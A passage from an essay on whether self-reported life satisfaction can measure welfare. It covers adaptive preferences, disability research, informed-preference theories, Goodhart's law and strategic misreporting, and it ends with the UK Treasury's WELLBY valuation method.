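If self-deceptive enhancement inflates satisfaction scores, researchers could try to correct for this statistically. In Wojcik and colleagues' data, satisfaction was 0.73 points higher for each extra point of enhancement. If the nurse scores one point higher than her neighbour on enhancement, a researcher could subtract 0.73 from her satisfaction score before comparing the two.

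This would be right only if none of the extra satisfaction were real. Someone who believes she makes good decisions may worry less and enjoy her days more. Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that people who think well of themselves often cope better with threats and have more satisfying relationships. If θ is the share of the 0.73 points that is misreporting, the correct adjustment is

0.73 × θ × difference in enhancement.

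If θ is 1, the researcher should subtract all 0.73 points, but if it is 0, subtracting anything would penalise the nurse for being an optimist. The questionnaires alone can't reveal θ, because the same correlation would appear in either case. The analysis of smiles and speeches was an attempt to estimate it. The results suggest that a good part of the satisfaction gap between conservatives and liberals is misreporting, but only if both groups show their happiness in the same way.

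The two questionnaires also overlap. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people whether they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over. A woman who has made good choices could truthfully agree and also say she never regrets her decisions. Her satisfaction would then explain her high enhancement score, not the other way round.

Scales that measure a desire for approval have a similar problem. Andreoni and colleagues note that psychologists have treated helpfulness as a sign of wanting approval. Helpful people may report more happiness because they want to please, but happiness may also make people more helpful, and helping may make people happy.

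Subtracting enhancement scores therefore risks replacing one bias with another. Reporting a comparison both with and without the correction is safer. If two groups keep the same order either way, the dispute over optimism doesn't matter for that comparison.

### What might help

Researchers can also try to prevent motivated errors, or use evidence less affected by them. The remedies differ in whether they deal with lying, self-deception or both.

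| Remedy | Does it address lying? | Does it address self-deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | Yes | No |
| Ratings by friends and relatives | Partly | Partly |
| Smiles, words and other behaviour | Partly, since people can pose | Yes, if the signs mean the same for everyone |
| Momentary sampling | Only if the answers are private | Partly |

The best evidence is on the effect of anonymity. People report slightly more happiness in personal interviews than on questionnaires, but those who agree to be interviewed may be more sociable and therefore happier. Reisinger (2022), in *Subjective well-being and social desirability*, avoided this problem by using surveys that randomly assigned people to different ways of answering. People who couldn't answer anonymously overstated their happiness and understated their depression compared with those who could.

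A list experiment conceals each person's answer even from the researchers. Suppose each person in one random group reads four harmless statements and says how many are true of them, without saying which. A second group does the same with those four statements plus "I am unhappy with my life". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30 per cent of people are unhappy. If only 20 per cent admit it when asked directly, another 10 per cent are hiding it. But a woman who has convinced herself that she is happy won't count the extra statement, even when her answer is private.

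Friends can correct for both kinds of error because they don't share all of the nurse's motives. They may notice that she avoids her husband and draw the conclusion she resists. But their ratings, like those of the interviewers in Illinois, may share some of her bias if she acts happy around them too. Her husband sees more of the marriage than they do but has his own reasons to think it's happy. The most useful informant is someone who sees her often and would lose nothing by learning that she was miserable.

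Behavioural signs don't depend on a person's opinion of her own life, so they could reveal unhappiness that she denies even to herself. They are better suited to following one person over time than to comparing groups with different customs. If a nurse used to laugh at home and now laughs only at work, how readily she laughs in general can't explain the change.

Momentary sampling helps most with self-deception about the marriage as a whole. The nurse would have to misjudge her mood evening after evening to protect her belief, and each answer is only weak evidence of whether she should have married him. The method won't help if she calls her misery tiredness every time, or if she chooses cheerful answers because her husband might see the phone.

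When people's momentary answers disagree with their overall verdict, the researcher still has to explain why. A father whose evenings with his children average 4 out of 10 may rate being a parent a 9. He may be deceiving himself about the evenings, or he may know exactly how tiring they are and value raising his children for reasons that have little to do with how he feels during them.

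## Can a sincere and accurate report still be a poor guide to welfare?

The father who rates parenthood a 9 after evenings that average 4 may be reporting his feelings honestly and accurately. But even if every survey answer were free of lies, self-deception and lapses of memory, two doubts would remain about using the answers to measure welfare. People can be satisfied with very little because they have never had the chance of more, and they can be satisfied because they don't know what is going on around them.

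### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to introduce adaptive preferences, preferences that have narrowed to what a person can get. If welfare consists in getting what we want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

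A fox who thinks ripe grapes are sour has a false belief, but he could also stop wanting them without believing anything false. The second case is harder for self-report. Suppose our nurse wanted to be a doctor when she was eighteen, but her parents would pay only for her brother's studies, and within a year she no longer wanted to be one. She doesn't tell herself that medicine is dull, and she has no hidden regret, so she is right when she says she is satisfied with her career.

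People adjust their wants all the time, often wisely, so we need some way to tell which adjustments should worry us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) describes two tests. Elster asked whether the preference formed without reflection, because the person believed the alternative was out of reach. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum asks whether the person has settled for something worse. The tests can give different results. A woman who thinks hard about her violent marriage and decides to make her peace with it passes Elster's test but fails Nussbaum's. A man who gradually loses his taste for cigarettes because the local shop has stopped selling them fails Elster's test, though he is better off.

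### Content with very little

Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for years learn to expect little and to enjoy what they have, so their satisfaction can hide how deprived they are. He often cited a survey held near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which about half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen did not think the widows were healthier. A doctor could have checked their health, but there is no similar way to check what ambitions a satisfied person might have had.

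If Sen is right, a government that helps the least satisfied people first will often help the wrong ones. A landless labourer who expects nothing may rate his satisfaction at 7, while a businessman who has just lost half his fortune rates his at 5. Sen and Nussbaum therefore wanted governments to look at people's capabilities, or what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely.

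A hedonist can agree that the labourer deserves help without agreeing that he is badly off. Someone can treat us unjustly without making us unhappy, and Sen's examples may persuade us partly because they involve injustice. But the hedonist must then say that teaching poor people to be content would do them as much good as feeding them, if both made them equally happy.

Other critics object that overruling people about their own lives is disrespectful and often mistaken. Early versions of Nussbaum's own list of capabilities, for example, included the use of all five senses. Since she thought a flourishing life needed every item, this meant that no blind or deaf person could flourish. From about 2000 she reworded the list to recognise how well many disabled people live. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) describes the dilemma: refusing to believe people who already have little voice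 does them an injustice, but if we always accept their contentment at face value, we may fail to notice oppression.

### What patients say and what outsiders expect

Disability and chronic illness are the best-studied test of this dispute, because patients rate their lives much higher than healthy people expect. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods at sampled moments over a week. The two groups' moods differed only slightly.

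The size of this effect is easy to exaggerate. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023) reviews the research and finds that disabled people in wealthy countries typically report good lives, but on average report lower well-being than other people. In a famous 1978 study, 29 people with spinal cord injuries remembered their earlier happiness as 4.41 out of 5 and rated their happiness about a year after the accident at 2.96. The later rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, but the fall was very large, even if they remembered the past as rosier than it was. Hiller's paper corrects the common belief that this study showed accident victims soon returning to their old level of happiness. Loewenstein and Ubel cite the same study as evidence that patients' moods are close to those of healthy people.

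Averages also hide large differences between conditions. *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025) says that people with spinal cord injuries report a much lower quality of life than people with schizophrenia do, while adults born with cerebral palsy or spina bifida report about as much well-being as other people.

Patients might rate their lives highly because they are putting on a brave face. To test this, Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues telephoned people with Parkinson's disease. They told half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half that it came from university researchers interested in local people's satisfaction. The second group did not know that the callers knew about their illness, yet both groups reported the same average satisfaction. This makes it unlikely that patients exaggerate specifically for medical researchers, but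 it doesn't rule out that some put on a brave face for everyone.

Patients may also rescale their ratings, so that someone who has been through the worst weeks after an injury calls an ordinary day a 9. The researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without, to rate life with the illness and 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. Patients rated their own illness higher than healthy people did, but they did not rate the other circumstances higher. They also ranked their illness as less serious relative to the others, which a shift of the whole scale could not explain.

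If the high ratings are mostly real, patients must have adapted, and different theories of welfare count different kinds of adaptation as gains. A man who learns to get around in a wheelchair can do more than he could before, which is good for him on almost any theory. If he gives up climbing and takes up chess, he gets more of what he wants, so a desire theorist will say he is better off. If he stops noticing a discomfort, a hedonist will say the same. An objective list theorist would count the new goal or the lost discomfort as a gain only if it brought him pleasure or some other good on the list.

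### Eighteen months for a working bowel

People with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, report moods similar to other people's. In a time trade-off over 10 years, Loewenstein and Ubel found that the median patient would give up 18 months to have normal bowels, so the weight for a year with a colostomy is

(120 − 18) ÷ 120 = 0.85.

Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years. Someone who cared only about her mood, and whose mood was as good as a healthy person's, should refuse to give up any.

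Loewenstein and Ubel concluded that people care about things that mood doesn't capture, such as what they are able to do and whether their lives have meaning. A ministry that looked only at mood might see little reason to prevent paraplegia. They found further support in an exercise that asked healthy people to recall how their feelings about past events had faded. After the exercise, people rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. But in time trade-offs and standard gambles, they were still willing to sacrifice about as much to avoid a disability. They apparently accepted that they would adapt and still didn't want to be disabled.

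People also care about when good and bad things happen. In another study, the median person would give up more than seven months of healthy life to improve one aspect of their care, such as pain relief, in their last month of life. Someone who only added up good and bad moments would rarely give up that much, unless the last month was extraordinarily bad.

Relying on choices instead of reports doesn't solve the problem, because people choose badly too. Ubel and colleagues described two operations for colon cancer, both of which cure 80 per cent of patients without complications. The other 20 per cent die after the simpler operation, while after the alternative 16 per cent die and 4 per cent survive with a complication, such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90 per cent of people said they would prefer each complication to death, which makes the alternative better for them, but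 most chose the simpler operation.

For this reason Loewenstein and Ubel argue that neither experience nor choice is an adequate standard on its own. They propose telling patients how people with each outcome feel from day to day, then letting the patients decide. For public spending, a random sample of citizens would hear the same evidence and discuss it before recommending a policy. The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much weight the citizens should give each kind of evidence. The colostomy patients' 18 months may also partly reflect a forecasting error, since they had to predict how much better life would be without the colostomy.

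### Whose word counts?

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends disabled people who say that their lives are as good as anyone's. She argues that a physical disability is a "mere difference", which doesn't by itself make a person worse off, though other people's treatment of her may. Suppose a deaf woman says she is glad to be deaf and someone calls this an adaptive preference. By Nussbaum's test, he is claiming that she has settled for something worse. But they disagree about whether deafness is worse, so he needs independent evidence that it is before he can dismiss her answer on those grounds. In a reply to two critics, Barnes (2016) adds that arguing about a marginalised group raises special problems of knowledge, which she thinks the critics had ignored.

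The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whatever test we choose should apply to everyone. Parents change their goals a great deal when they have a child, and few people dismiss a mother's satisfaction because she has adapted to having no free evenings. Much of what disabled people say is also about their activities, which others can check. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed, wrote that she ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, travelled, and took a blender to restaurants so she could eat lobster with her friends.

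Barnes gives a strong defence of what disabled people say about how their lives are going. Her argument gives less support to the claim that disability makes no difference, because that claim compares a person's life with one they haven't lived. A woman who has been deaf from birth doesn't know how she would have fared with hearing, and her hearing critic doesn't know what it is like to be her. Large surveys, which rely on disabled people's own reports, can partly fill this gap. Anyone who trusts those reports should also accept that disabled people's average wellbeing is lower. Hiller thinks discrimination explains part of the difference but not all of it, since pain and poor sleep play a large part in conditions such as multiple sclerosis.

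### The deceived businessman

A man dies believing that his family loved him, his town respected him and his firm was doing well. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbours wanted his donations. His business partner had been stealing from the firm, which was about to fail. Unlike a self-deceiver, he had no reason to suspect any of this. Petersen (2008) uses the case in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* to examine L. W. Sumner's theory of welfare. Plant (2025) calls Sumner arguably the leading proponent of the view that welfare is satisfaction with one's life.

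For a hedonist, the businessman's life went very well. Desire theorists disagree. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit considers someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. On one view, the only desires that count are those whose fulfilment he can detect by introspection, so deception doesn't make him worse off as long as he believes nobody is deceiving him. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all his desires about his own life, being deceived makes him worse off whether or not he finds out.

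Sumner wanted welfare to depend on the person's own view of his life, provided that view did not rest on a misunderstanding. He therefore required satisfaction to be informed, meaning that more information would not change the person's verdict. If the businessman would have called his life a farce once he knew the facts, his satisfaction was not welfare. Sumner also accepts the businessman's verdict if he would still have called his life great.

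Sumner also required satisfaction to be autonomous, because of Sen's examples. In his view, the trouble with a beggar's or an oppressed housewife's contentment is that they "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", not that they value the wrong things. Sumner therefore doesn't need a list of what is good for people, as Nussbaum does. But if a woman's satisfaction isn't autonomous, then under Sumner's theory we should distrust her rating of 8, and we can't use the theory to work out what number should replace it.

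Petersen doubts the information requirement. Following Fred Feldman, he suggests that we pity the businessman because we can't help imagining that he will find out. We might also judge him differently if he had preferred not to know. Weijers (2017) also warns that many such cases are misleading, especially unrealistic ones, in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*

Petersen's own counterexample is about misery. A stranger points a toy gun at your head, says he will shoot when he has counted to ten, counts to ten and walks away. Your terror depended on believing the gun was real, so if only informed experiences count, you were not badly off during those ten seconds, which is absurd. Sumner could answer that even after learning about the toy you would call those seconds dreadful. But then the assessment of your welfare depends on what you would say afterwards, and as Petersen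 notes, Sumner doesn't settle which later verdict counts. The businessman might call his life a farce in the week he learned the truth and a good life ten years later.

### What would she want if she knew?

The economist John Harsanyi excluded some preferences on similar grounds. He used "informed preferences" to mean those a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, explains that Harsanyi also excluded preferences that were not genuine. His examples include a neurotic who washes his hands far too often and people who have deceived themselves into liking fashionable but obscure art.

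Ng, a hedonist, asks why these preferences shouldn't count. Curing the hand-washer would be good for him, but denying him water while he was still ill would be bad. Ng thinks the only good explanation is that the cure would make him happier and the lack of water would make him miserable. He also describes a woman who finds a box containing a photograph of a soldier raping her mother. Even if someone tells her what is inside, she may be too curious not to look. Her preference to look is informed, but satisfying it would only hurt her. Ng argues that since Harsanyi already rejects ignorant and compulsive preferences, he should accept happiness as the standard.

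Ng's other argument is about people who care for others. Suppose a nurse wants her own welfare plus half of her daughter's, while the daughter wants only her own. With Ng's numbers, a government choosing between two policies would face these totals:

| | Daughter's welfare | Nurse's welfare | Total welfare | Total of what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Policy Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

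Policy X produces more welfare. Policy Y satisfies preferences better, but only because the daughter's welfare counts once for herself and again, at half weight, through her mother. If the daughter's success also makes the nurse happy, Ng includes that happiness in the nurse's welfare. He excludes only the nurse's concern for her daughter beyond that happiness.

The table is a good reason to leave some preferences out when adding up people's welfare, but it doesn't show that happiness is all that matters to each person. Harsanyi, too, could reject the hand-washer's preference, because the man wishes he were free of it, and still count a scientist's wish to make a discovery that will bring her little joy. Ng would reply that her wish matters only for the happiness it brings to her or others, which is what hedonists and desire theorists have always disputed. Harsanyi's filter is also hard to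 use. Ng himself thought it debatable to call lovers of obscure art self-deceived, and a critic who does so may simply dislike their taste.

### Preferences as evidence

In 2009 the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argued that preferences can be evidence of welfare, though satisfying a preference does not in itself make a person better off. On their view, preferences are evidence only when people are seeking their own benefit and are good judges of what will benefit them. The nurse who took a job for her children's sake was not seeking her own benefit, and the people who chose the more deadly cancer operation were not good judges of theirs.

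On this view we ask whether the real nurse was thinking of herself and was in a position to know, so we don't have to invent a perfectly informed nurse and guess what she would want. A person can be a good judge of some matters and not others. A patient who has had a colostomy for five years is a better judge of life with one than a healthy taxpayer. But we need some idea of what a person's welfare is to call her a good judge of it, so Barnes's warning about circular arguments applies here too.

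Suppose the nurse who once wanted to be a doctor also has a colostomy and a husband who has carefully hidden an affair. She enjoys most of her days and sincerely rates her satisfaction with life as 8.

| View | Medicine, which she no longer wants | The colostomy | The affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism (Ng) | Keep the 8 | Keep the 8 | Keep the 8 |
| Present desires about her own life | Keep the 8 | Lower it, unless her 8 allows for her wish to be rid of it | Lower it if she wants a faithful husband |
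| Informed preferences (Harsanyi) | Lower it if she would want to be a doctor when fully informed | Lower it if she would still want to be rid of it | Lower it if she would mind |
| Informed, autonomous satisfaction (Sumner) | Distrust it if she never formed her own aims | Keep the 8, since she knows about it | Use the answer she would give if she knew |
| Capabilities (Nussbaum) | Count the lost opportunity, whatever she says | Count what it stops her doing | Count any harm to the relationship |
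| Preferences as evidence (Hausman and McPherson) | Give her view less weight | Give her view a lot of weight | Give her view little weight |

A researcher could learn more about the colostomy by asking the woman how many months of life she would give up to be rid of it. He could also ask how she came to give up medicine, though she may not know. He couldn't find out what she would say about the affair without telling her about it, and telling her would change the life she had rated.

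## What happens to the answers when decisions depend on them?

Until now nobody has had much to gain from the nurse's answer. Suppose the government decides to judge her town council by its residents' average life satisfaction, and pays the council a bonus for every tenth of a point the average rises. The council now wants her 7 to become an 8, and it has five ways to raise the average.

| Way to raise the average | What the council might do | Does welfare rise? |
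|---|---|---|
| Improve people's lives | Repair damp flats | Yes |
| Reward a false answer | Hint that high scores will bring the town money | No |
| Encourage a flattering belief | Advertise how lucky people are to live there | Only if the belief comforts them more than it harms them |
| Change what the scale means | Describe life in a war zone just before the question | Not unless the comparison also cheers them up |
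| Change who answers | Send fewer reminders to the poorest streets | No |

Only the first of the five methods necessarily makes anyone better off. The ministry sees the average but not the method used, so it pays the same bonus for all five.

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once officials try to use it for control. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, apply this principle, known as Goodhart's law, to satisfaction data. Before councils are offered a bonus for high housing satisfaction scores, towns with high scores may really have better housing. Afterwards, some will have high scores because their councils tried to raise the score rather than improve the housing. The earlier data were not wrong, but they were collected when councils had no reason to interfere. Frey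 and Stutzer also cite Robert Lucas's related argument from 1976 that people change their expectations and behaviour when policy changes, so a model based on the old policy can mislead anyone planning a new one.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Decisions based on a measure can go wrong even if nobody reacts to it. Suppose a ministry picks, from 100 schemes, the one with the highest reported effect on welfare. The schemes' true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the reported effects follow the same curve and are unrelated to the true effects.

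On average, that report will be about 3.55. Because welfare and error vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average, so the scheme really offers about 1.77. The best of the 100 schemes offers about 2.51, but the ministry can't tell which one it is. In general,

welfare of the chosen scheme = 2.51 × w² ÷ √(w² + e²),

where w is the standard deviation of welfare and e that of the error. If the errors are twice as large, the winning report rises to 5.61 while the welfare behind it falls to 1.12.

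The ministry has still done much better than by choosing at random, which would give it 0 on average, but it would be wrong to expect a gain of 3.55. Searching more schemes increases the real gain, but also increases the gap between that gain and the best report. With 10,000 schemes, the best report is about 5.45 and the real gain about 2.72. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, Stutzer (2019) similarly warns that when policy trials compete, the intervention that does best is more likely than the others to be a false positive, and may disappoint when a government extends it to everyone.

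All this assumes that very large errors are rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than under a bell curve, choosing the scheme with the best report can be worthless. Suppose the reports on 99 of 100 schemes are exactly right, but in the other scheme staff stood over people as they filled in the form, which added 10 to the result. The errors still have a standard deviation of about 1, and reports still correlate with welfare at about 0.71. But the scheme with the inflated report will almost always come first, and its true effect is 0 on average.

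Researchers usually defend satisfaction scores by showing that they correlate with other signs of a good life. Here the correlation is the same in both cases, even though one choice gains 1.77 and the other gains nothing, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Comparing more schemes does not help if the error is heavy-tailed and welfare is not, because the top-scoring scheme will increasingly be the one with the largest error. A scale that stops at 10 limits the error, but if towns really differ by only a few tenths of a point, a town whose officials add a whole point will still come first.

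### The cheapest points

Rewards add to the errors that selection picks out, because they give people a reason to create new ones. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, employees shift effort to them from the others. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or good manners. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed salary, even though it gives employees less reason to work hard at any task.

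The council faces a similar choice between real improvements and cheaper ways of raising the score. Suppose 5 per cent of its residents average 4 out of 10 and the rest average 7.2. The town's average is

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 7.2 = 7.04.

If the council stops chasing the unhappiest 5 per cent for replies and they don't answer, the average rises by 0.16 points to 7.2.

Raising satisfaction as much by honest means could take years. *Happiness and public choice* (Frey and Stutzer, 2010) describes a study of West Germany between 1984 and 2004, when regional unemployment ranged from about 4 to almost 20 per cent. A rise from the lowest rate to the highest lowered private-sector employees' satisfaction by 0.56 points. If the effect is linear, the council would have to cut unemployment by four or five percentage points to raise employees' satisfaction by 0.16. People who found work would gain more,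 but a council that can get its bonus by changing a mailing list has little financial reason to cut unemployment.

### A park or a road

The people answering can also have something to gain from their answers. Suppose the council has money for either a park or a road, asks three residents to rate each from 0 to 10, and builds whichever gets the higher total. The nurse and her neighbour slightly prefer the park. A delivery driver badly needs the road.

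| | Park, honest | Road, honest | Park, exaggerated | Road, exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Neighbour | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Driver | 2 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 19 | 20 | 10 |

If everyone is honest, the road wins, because it matters more to the driver than the park does to the other two together. If everyone exaggerates, the park wins, because the ratings then work like a majority vote. The council can no longer tell how strongly anyone feels.

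People who care least about the outcome gain the most influence by exaggerating. The nurse can stretch a one-point gap to ten, while the driver can only stretch his from seven to ten. If the nurse exaggerates and the others don't, the park wins 18 to 14. If the driver also exaggerates, he still loses 16 to 15.

Changing the rules doesn't solve the problem in general. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and no one person dictates the result, someone will sometimes do better by misreporting what she wants. Gibbard's version covers ratings as well as rankings. Suppose the council adds a library to the list, and the nurse's honest ratings are 10 for the park, 6 for the library and 0 for the road. If the library is the park's main rival, she should give it 0. If the park has no chance and the road might win,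 she should give the library 10. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, but the park would win however much the driver needed the road.

### Voting with a satisfaction score

People have a similar reason to misreport their life satisfaction once funding depends on the answers, even though the question doesn't mention parks or roads. Stutzer gives the example of a government that considers satisfaction when it divides money between regions. Suppose each region receives £100 a head for every point by which its average falls short of a fixed standard, and that the survey questions 1,000 people in the nurse's region. If she answers 0 instead of 7, the average falls by 0.007 points, which is worth 70p to her. If a tenth of those questioned do the same, the average falls by 0.7 points and everyone in the region gets £70, at the expense of regions where people answered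 honestly.

A measure is incentive-compatible if the truth is each person's best answer. A well-designed question about willingness to pay can meet this standard, but Stutzer knows of no measure of well-being that does. Nobody can observe the nurse's true satisfaction either, so she could misreport it without being caught.

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, expect that once a government makes a national happiness index its main goal, people will use their answers to reward or punish it. Left-wing voters under a right-wing government would understate their happiness, and right-wing voters would overstate theirs. Frey and Gallus accept that nobody can predict which way the index will move, since that depends on the size of each group and how much its members exaggerate.

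Errors of this kind could make a nation's reported happiness change after an election even if its actual happiness did not. Suppose 40 per cent of people support the government and add half a point to their answers, while 60 per cent oppose it and subtract half a point. The average is 0.1 points too low. If the opposition then wins, the 60 per cent start adding half a point and the 40 per cent start subtracting it, so the average becomes 0.1 points too high. The new government can announce a 0.2-point rise in satisfaction that comes entirely from the change in how people answer.

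If the government's supporters reported higher satisfaction, researchers would struggle to show that the rise was false, because those supporters may really be happier. Frey and Stutzer describe a study of ten European countries between 1975 and 2002, in which a rise of ten percentage points in unemployment lowered the probability of reporting high satisfaction by 13.4 points for left-wing people and 5.6 points for right-wing people. Inflation affected right-wing people more than left-wing people. If parties run the economy as their own voters prefer, those voters will honestly report more satisfaction when their party governs.

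The usual reply to Frey and Gallus is that one answer among thousands changes almost nothing, so people have no reason to lie. This is more convincing about someone who would lie for 70p than about someone who wants to express her anger at the government, since people vote even in elections that one vote won't decide. An honest answer also changes almost nothing, so only habit and conscience keep people truthful.

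Frey and Gallus think the dishonesty would hardly trouble most people. Andreoni and colleagues' coin-flip study suggests that Frey and Gallus underestimate people's reluctance to lie. Participants who could have claimed ten heads without being caught overstated their count by little more than half a head on average. Lying to spite a government may feel more justified than lying for 10 cents, but people would do it only if they knew the government used their answers, and many who fill in a long household survey probably don't know that.

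### Governments and their own index

Politicians have more to gain than any one respondent. Frey and Stutzer describe what a government tries to achieve as

G = G(H, P, I),

where H is the happiness of the population, P is the politicians' private benefits and I is their party's ideological goals. A government that is sure of re-election pursues this mixture, and one that is in doubt pursues votes. It therefore maximises happiness only when it is in doubt and the policies that win votes are also the ones that make people happy.

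Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, ask what would change if voters judged a government mainly by a published happiness index. Politicians could respond by reducing unemployment or improving schools, which would be desirable. But they could also hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day, or put questions about politics after the satisfaction question instead of before it. They could leave out prisoners, count visitors, or discard very low scores as insincere. If the index still fell, they could adopt a different one and claim that it was more scientific. They could also delete unhappy answers and invent happy ones.

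Frey and Gallus gave no example of a government that had rigged a happiness index in any of these ways. Their evidence is about other statistics. In 2012 *The Economist* reported that inflation in Argentina was close to 24 per cent, while the official figure was 9.7. The European Commission found "deliberate misreporting" of Greek deficit and debt figures. Several governments have lowered their unemployment figures by not counting the long-term unemployed.

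Defenders of happiness indices can reply to these cases that governments also manipulate the inflation rate, and nobody proposes to stop measuring inflation. Frey and Gallus answer that a happiness index would be more tempting to manipulate, because a government would have staked its reputation on one number, and easier to manipulate, because nobody could check that number against anything observable. An economist who doubts the official inflation rate can record prices herself, but she can't observe the nurse's satisfaction.

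She can, however, survey a fresh sample of people, as the Gallup World Poll does. If a statistics office dropped its unhappy respondents, its average would diverge from Gallup's, and someone would notice. A rival survey is less useful for detecting propaganda or strategic answers, because these could affect both surveys equally. In a dictatorship, people may also be afraid to tell any interviewer that they are unhappy. So in a democracy, outright fraud is easier to detect than Frey and Gallus suggest, but pressure on respondents is as hard to detect as they say.

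They may also overestimate how much a government gains from a false index. In a parliamentary debate in 2026, the British MP Peter Lamb said that well-being had predicted election results across Europe better than traditional economic measures. If he is right, votes may depend on how people feel, which a false average can't change. Voters can tell whether their own lives have got worse without official figures, though they may need such figures to judge the national debt.

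The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that governments would behave well, because voters still judge them on much besides a happiness index. This is true even though Bhutan adopted national happiness as a goal in the 1970s, and Britain, France, Germany and China had said by 2013 that they wanted to pursue it. Organisations that reward satisfaction scores directly, such as hospitals and universities, provide better evidence of what happens under pressure.

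### A price for a point of satisfaction

British officials use satisfaction data mainly to compare spending proposals. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how to do this within ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The unit is the well-being year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The housing organisation HACT reports in *Measuring life satisfaction* that the guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from the Treasury's value for a year in good health, and the high figure from estimates of how income affects satisfaction.

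The Scottish Government has used this method to value the benefit of moving people from unemployment into work. Suppose a job scheme finds work for 1,000 people and raises each person's satisfaction by half a point for a year. That is 500 WELLBYs, worth £6.5 million at the standard value and between £5 million and £8 million across the range. If the scheme costs £6 million and has no other benefits, it is worth the money at the standard value but not at the low end of the range.

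The guidance is still in force. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the manual that government departments must follow when they propose significant spending, keeps well-being valuation and refers officials to the supplementary guidance for the value of a WELLBY. According to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), Lamb asked Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, on 23 June whether she planned to update the guidance. She announced no update, but said the new Green Book "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing". The guidance lost some of its support in 2024, when the research centre What Works Wellbeing closed. The centre had published Nancy Hey's *Summary of HM Treasury’s Green Book* (2021) when the guidance came out. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, a network of government analysts meets regularly to discuss the methods.

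This use of satisfaction data gives respondents little reason to lie. Officials look for statistical relationships in large general surveys, such as the one between unemployment and satisfaction, and apply the results to a proposal. They don't ask a town's residents how much a new park would improve their lives. Someone who answered such a survey years ago couldn't have known which park or job scheme her answer would affect.

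Whoever chooses the evidence is tempted instead. Stutzer describes two studies of a 1972 British reform that kept pupils at school for an extra year. One found that the extra year raised their later life satisfaction, and the other found that it reduced it. Higher cigarette taxes went with greater happiness among likely smokers in the United States, but with lower satisfaction in the European Union. A department that wanted money for schools, or a tax on cigarettes, could cite whichever study suited it. Even an honest official who always picked the largest published effect would make the same mistake as the ministry with 100 schemes.

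The risk is greater when officials evaluate a scheme after it has started, because they may ask its clients how satisfied they are. If the unemployed people in the job scheme like the staff and think the scheme will close if scores are low, they have a reason to overstate their satisfaction.

### Protecting the answers

Frey and Gallus recommend using many indicators, because a government would find it hard to manipulate all of them and observers could compare one with another. In the selection model, if the ministry averages four reports on each of its 100 schemes and their errors are independent, the scheme it chooses will offer about 2.24 in welfare, instead of 1.77 with a single report. If half of the variation in the errors is common to all four reports, perhaps because grateful clients answer every question generously, the figure is only 1.97. Four questions about satisfaction are therefore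 less useful than one combined with hospital admissions, unemployment and a count of damp flats.

A government with several indicators can also choose which one to publish. If it publishes whichever of four equally noisy indicators looks best, the published figure will be about one standard deviation too high on average. Frey and Stutzer want governments to use a variety of indicators but also warn that politicians will switch to the most flattering one. A government can address both concerns by naming its indicators in advance and publishing all of them every year.

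An independent statistics office can prevent many of the remaining problems. Frey and Gallus suggest making the body that produces a happiness index as independent as the German or Swiss central bank. When they wrote, the bodies responsible were close to government, and some worked directly for the prime minister's office. Independent statisticians would have no reason to move the survey to Valentine's Day or to stop following up with unhappy people who hadn't replied. They could do little about a nurse who gives a low answer to annoy the government, or a council that advertises how lucky its residents are.

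The remaining safeguard is to make decisions depend less on the answers. The Green Book tells officials not to judge value for money on a single summary figure alone, and not to reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a fixed threshold. An official who inflates the well-being benefits can still improve a proposal's chances, but cannot guarantee its approval.

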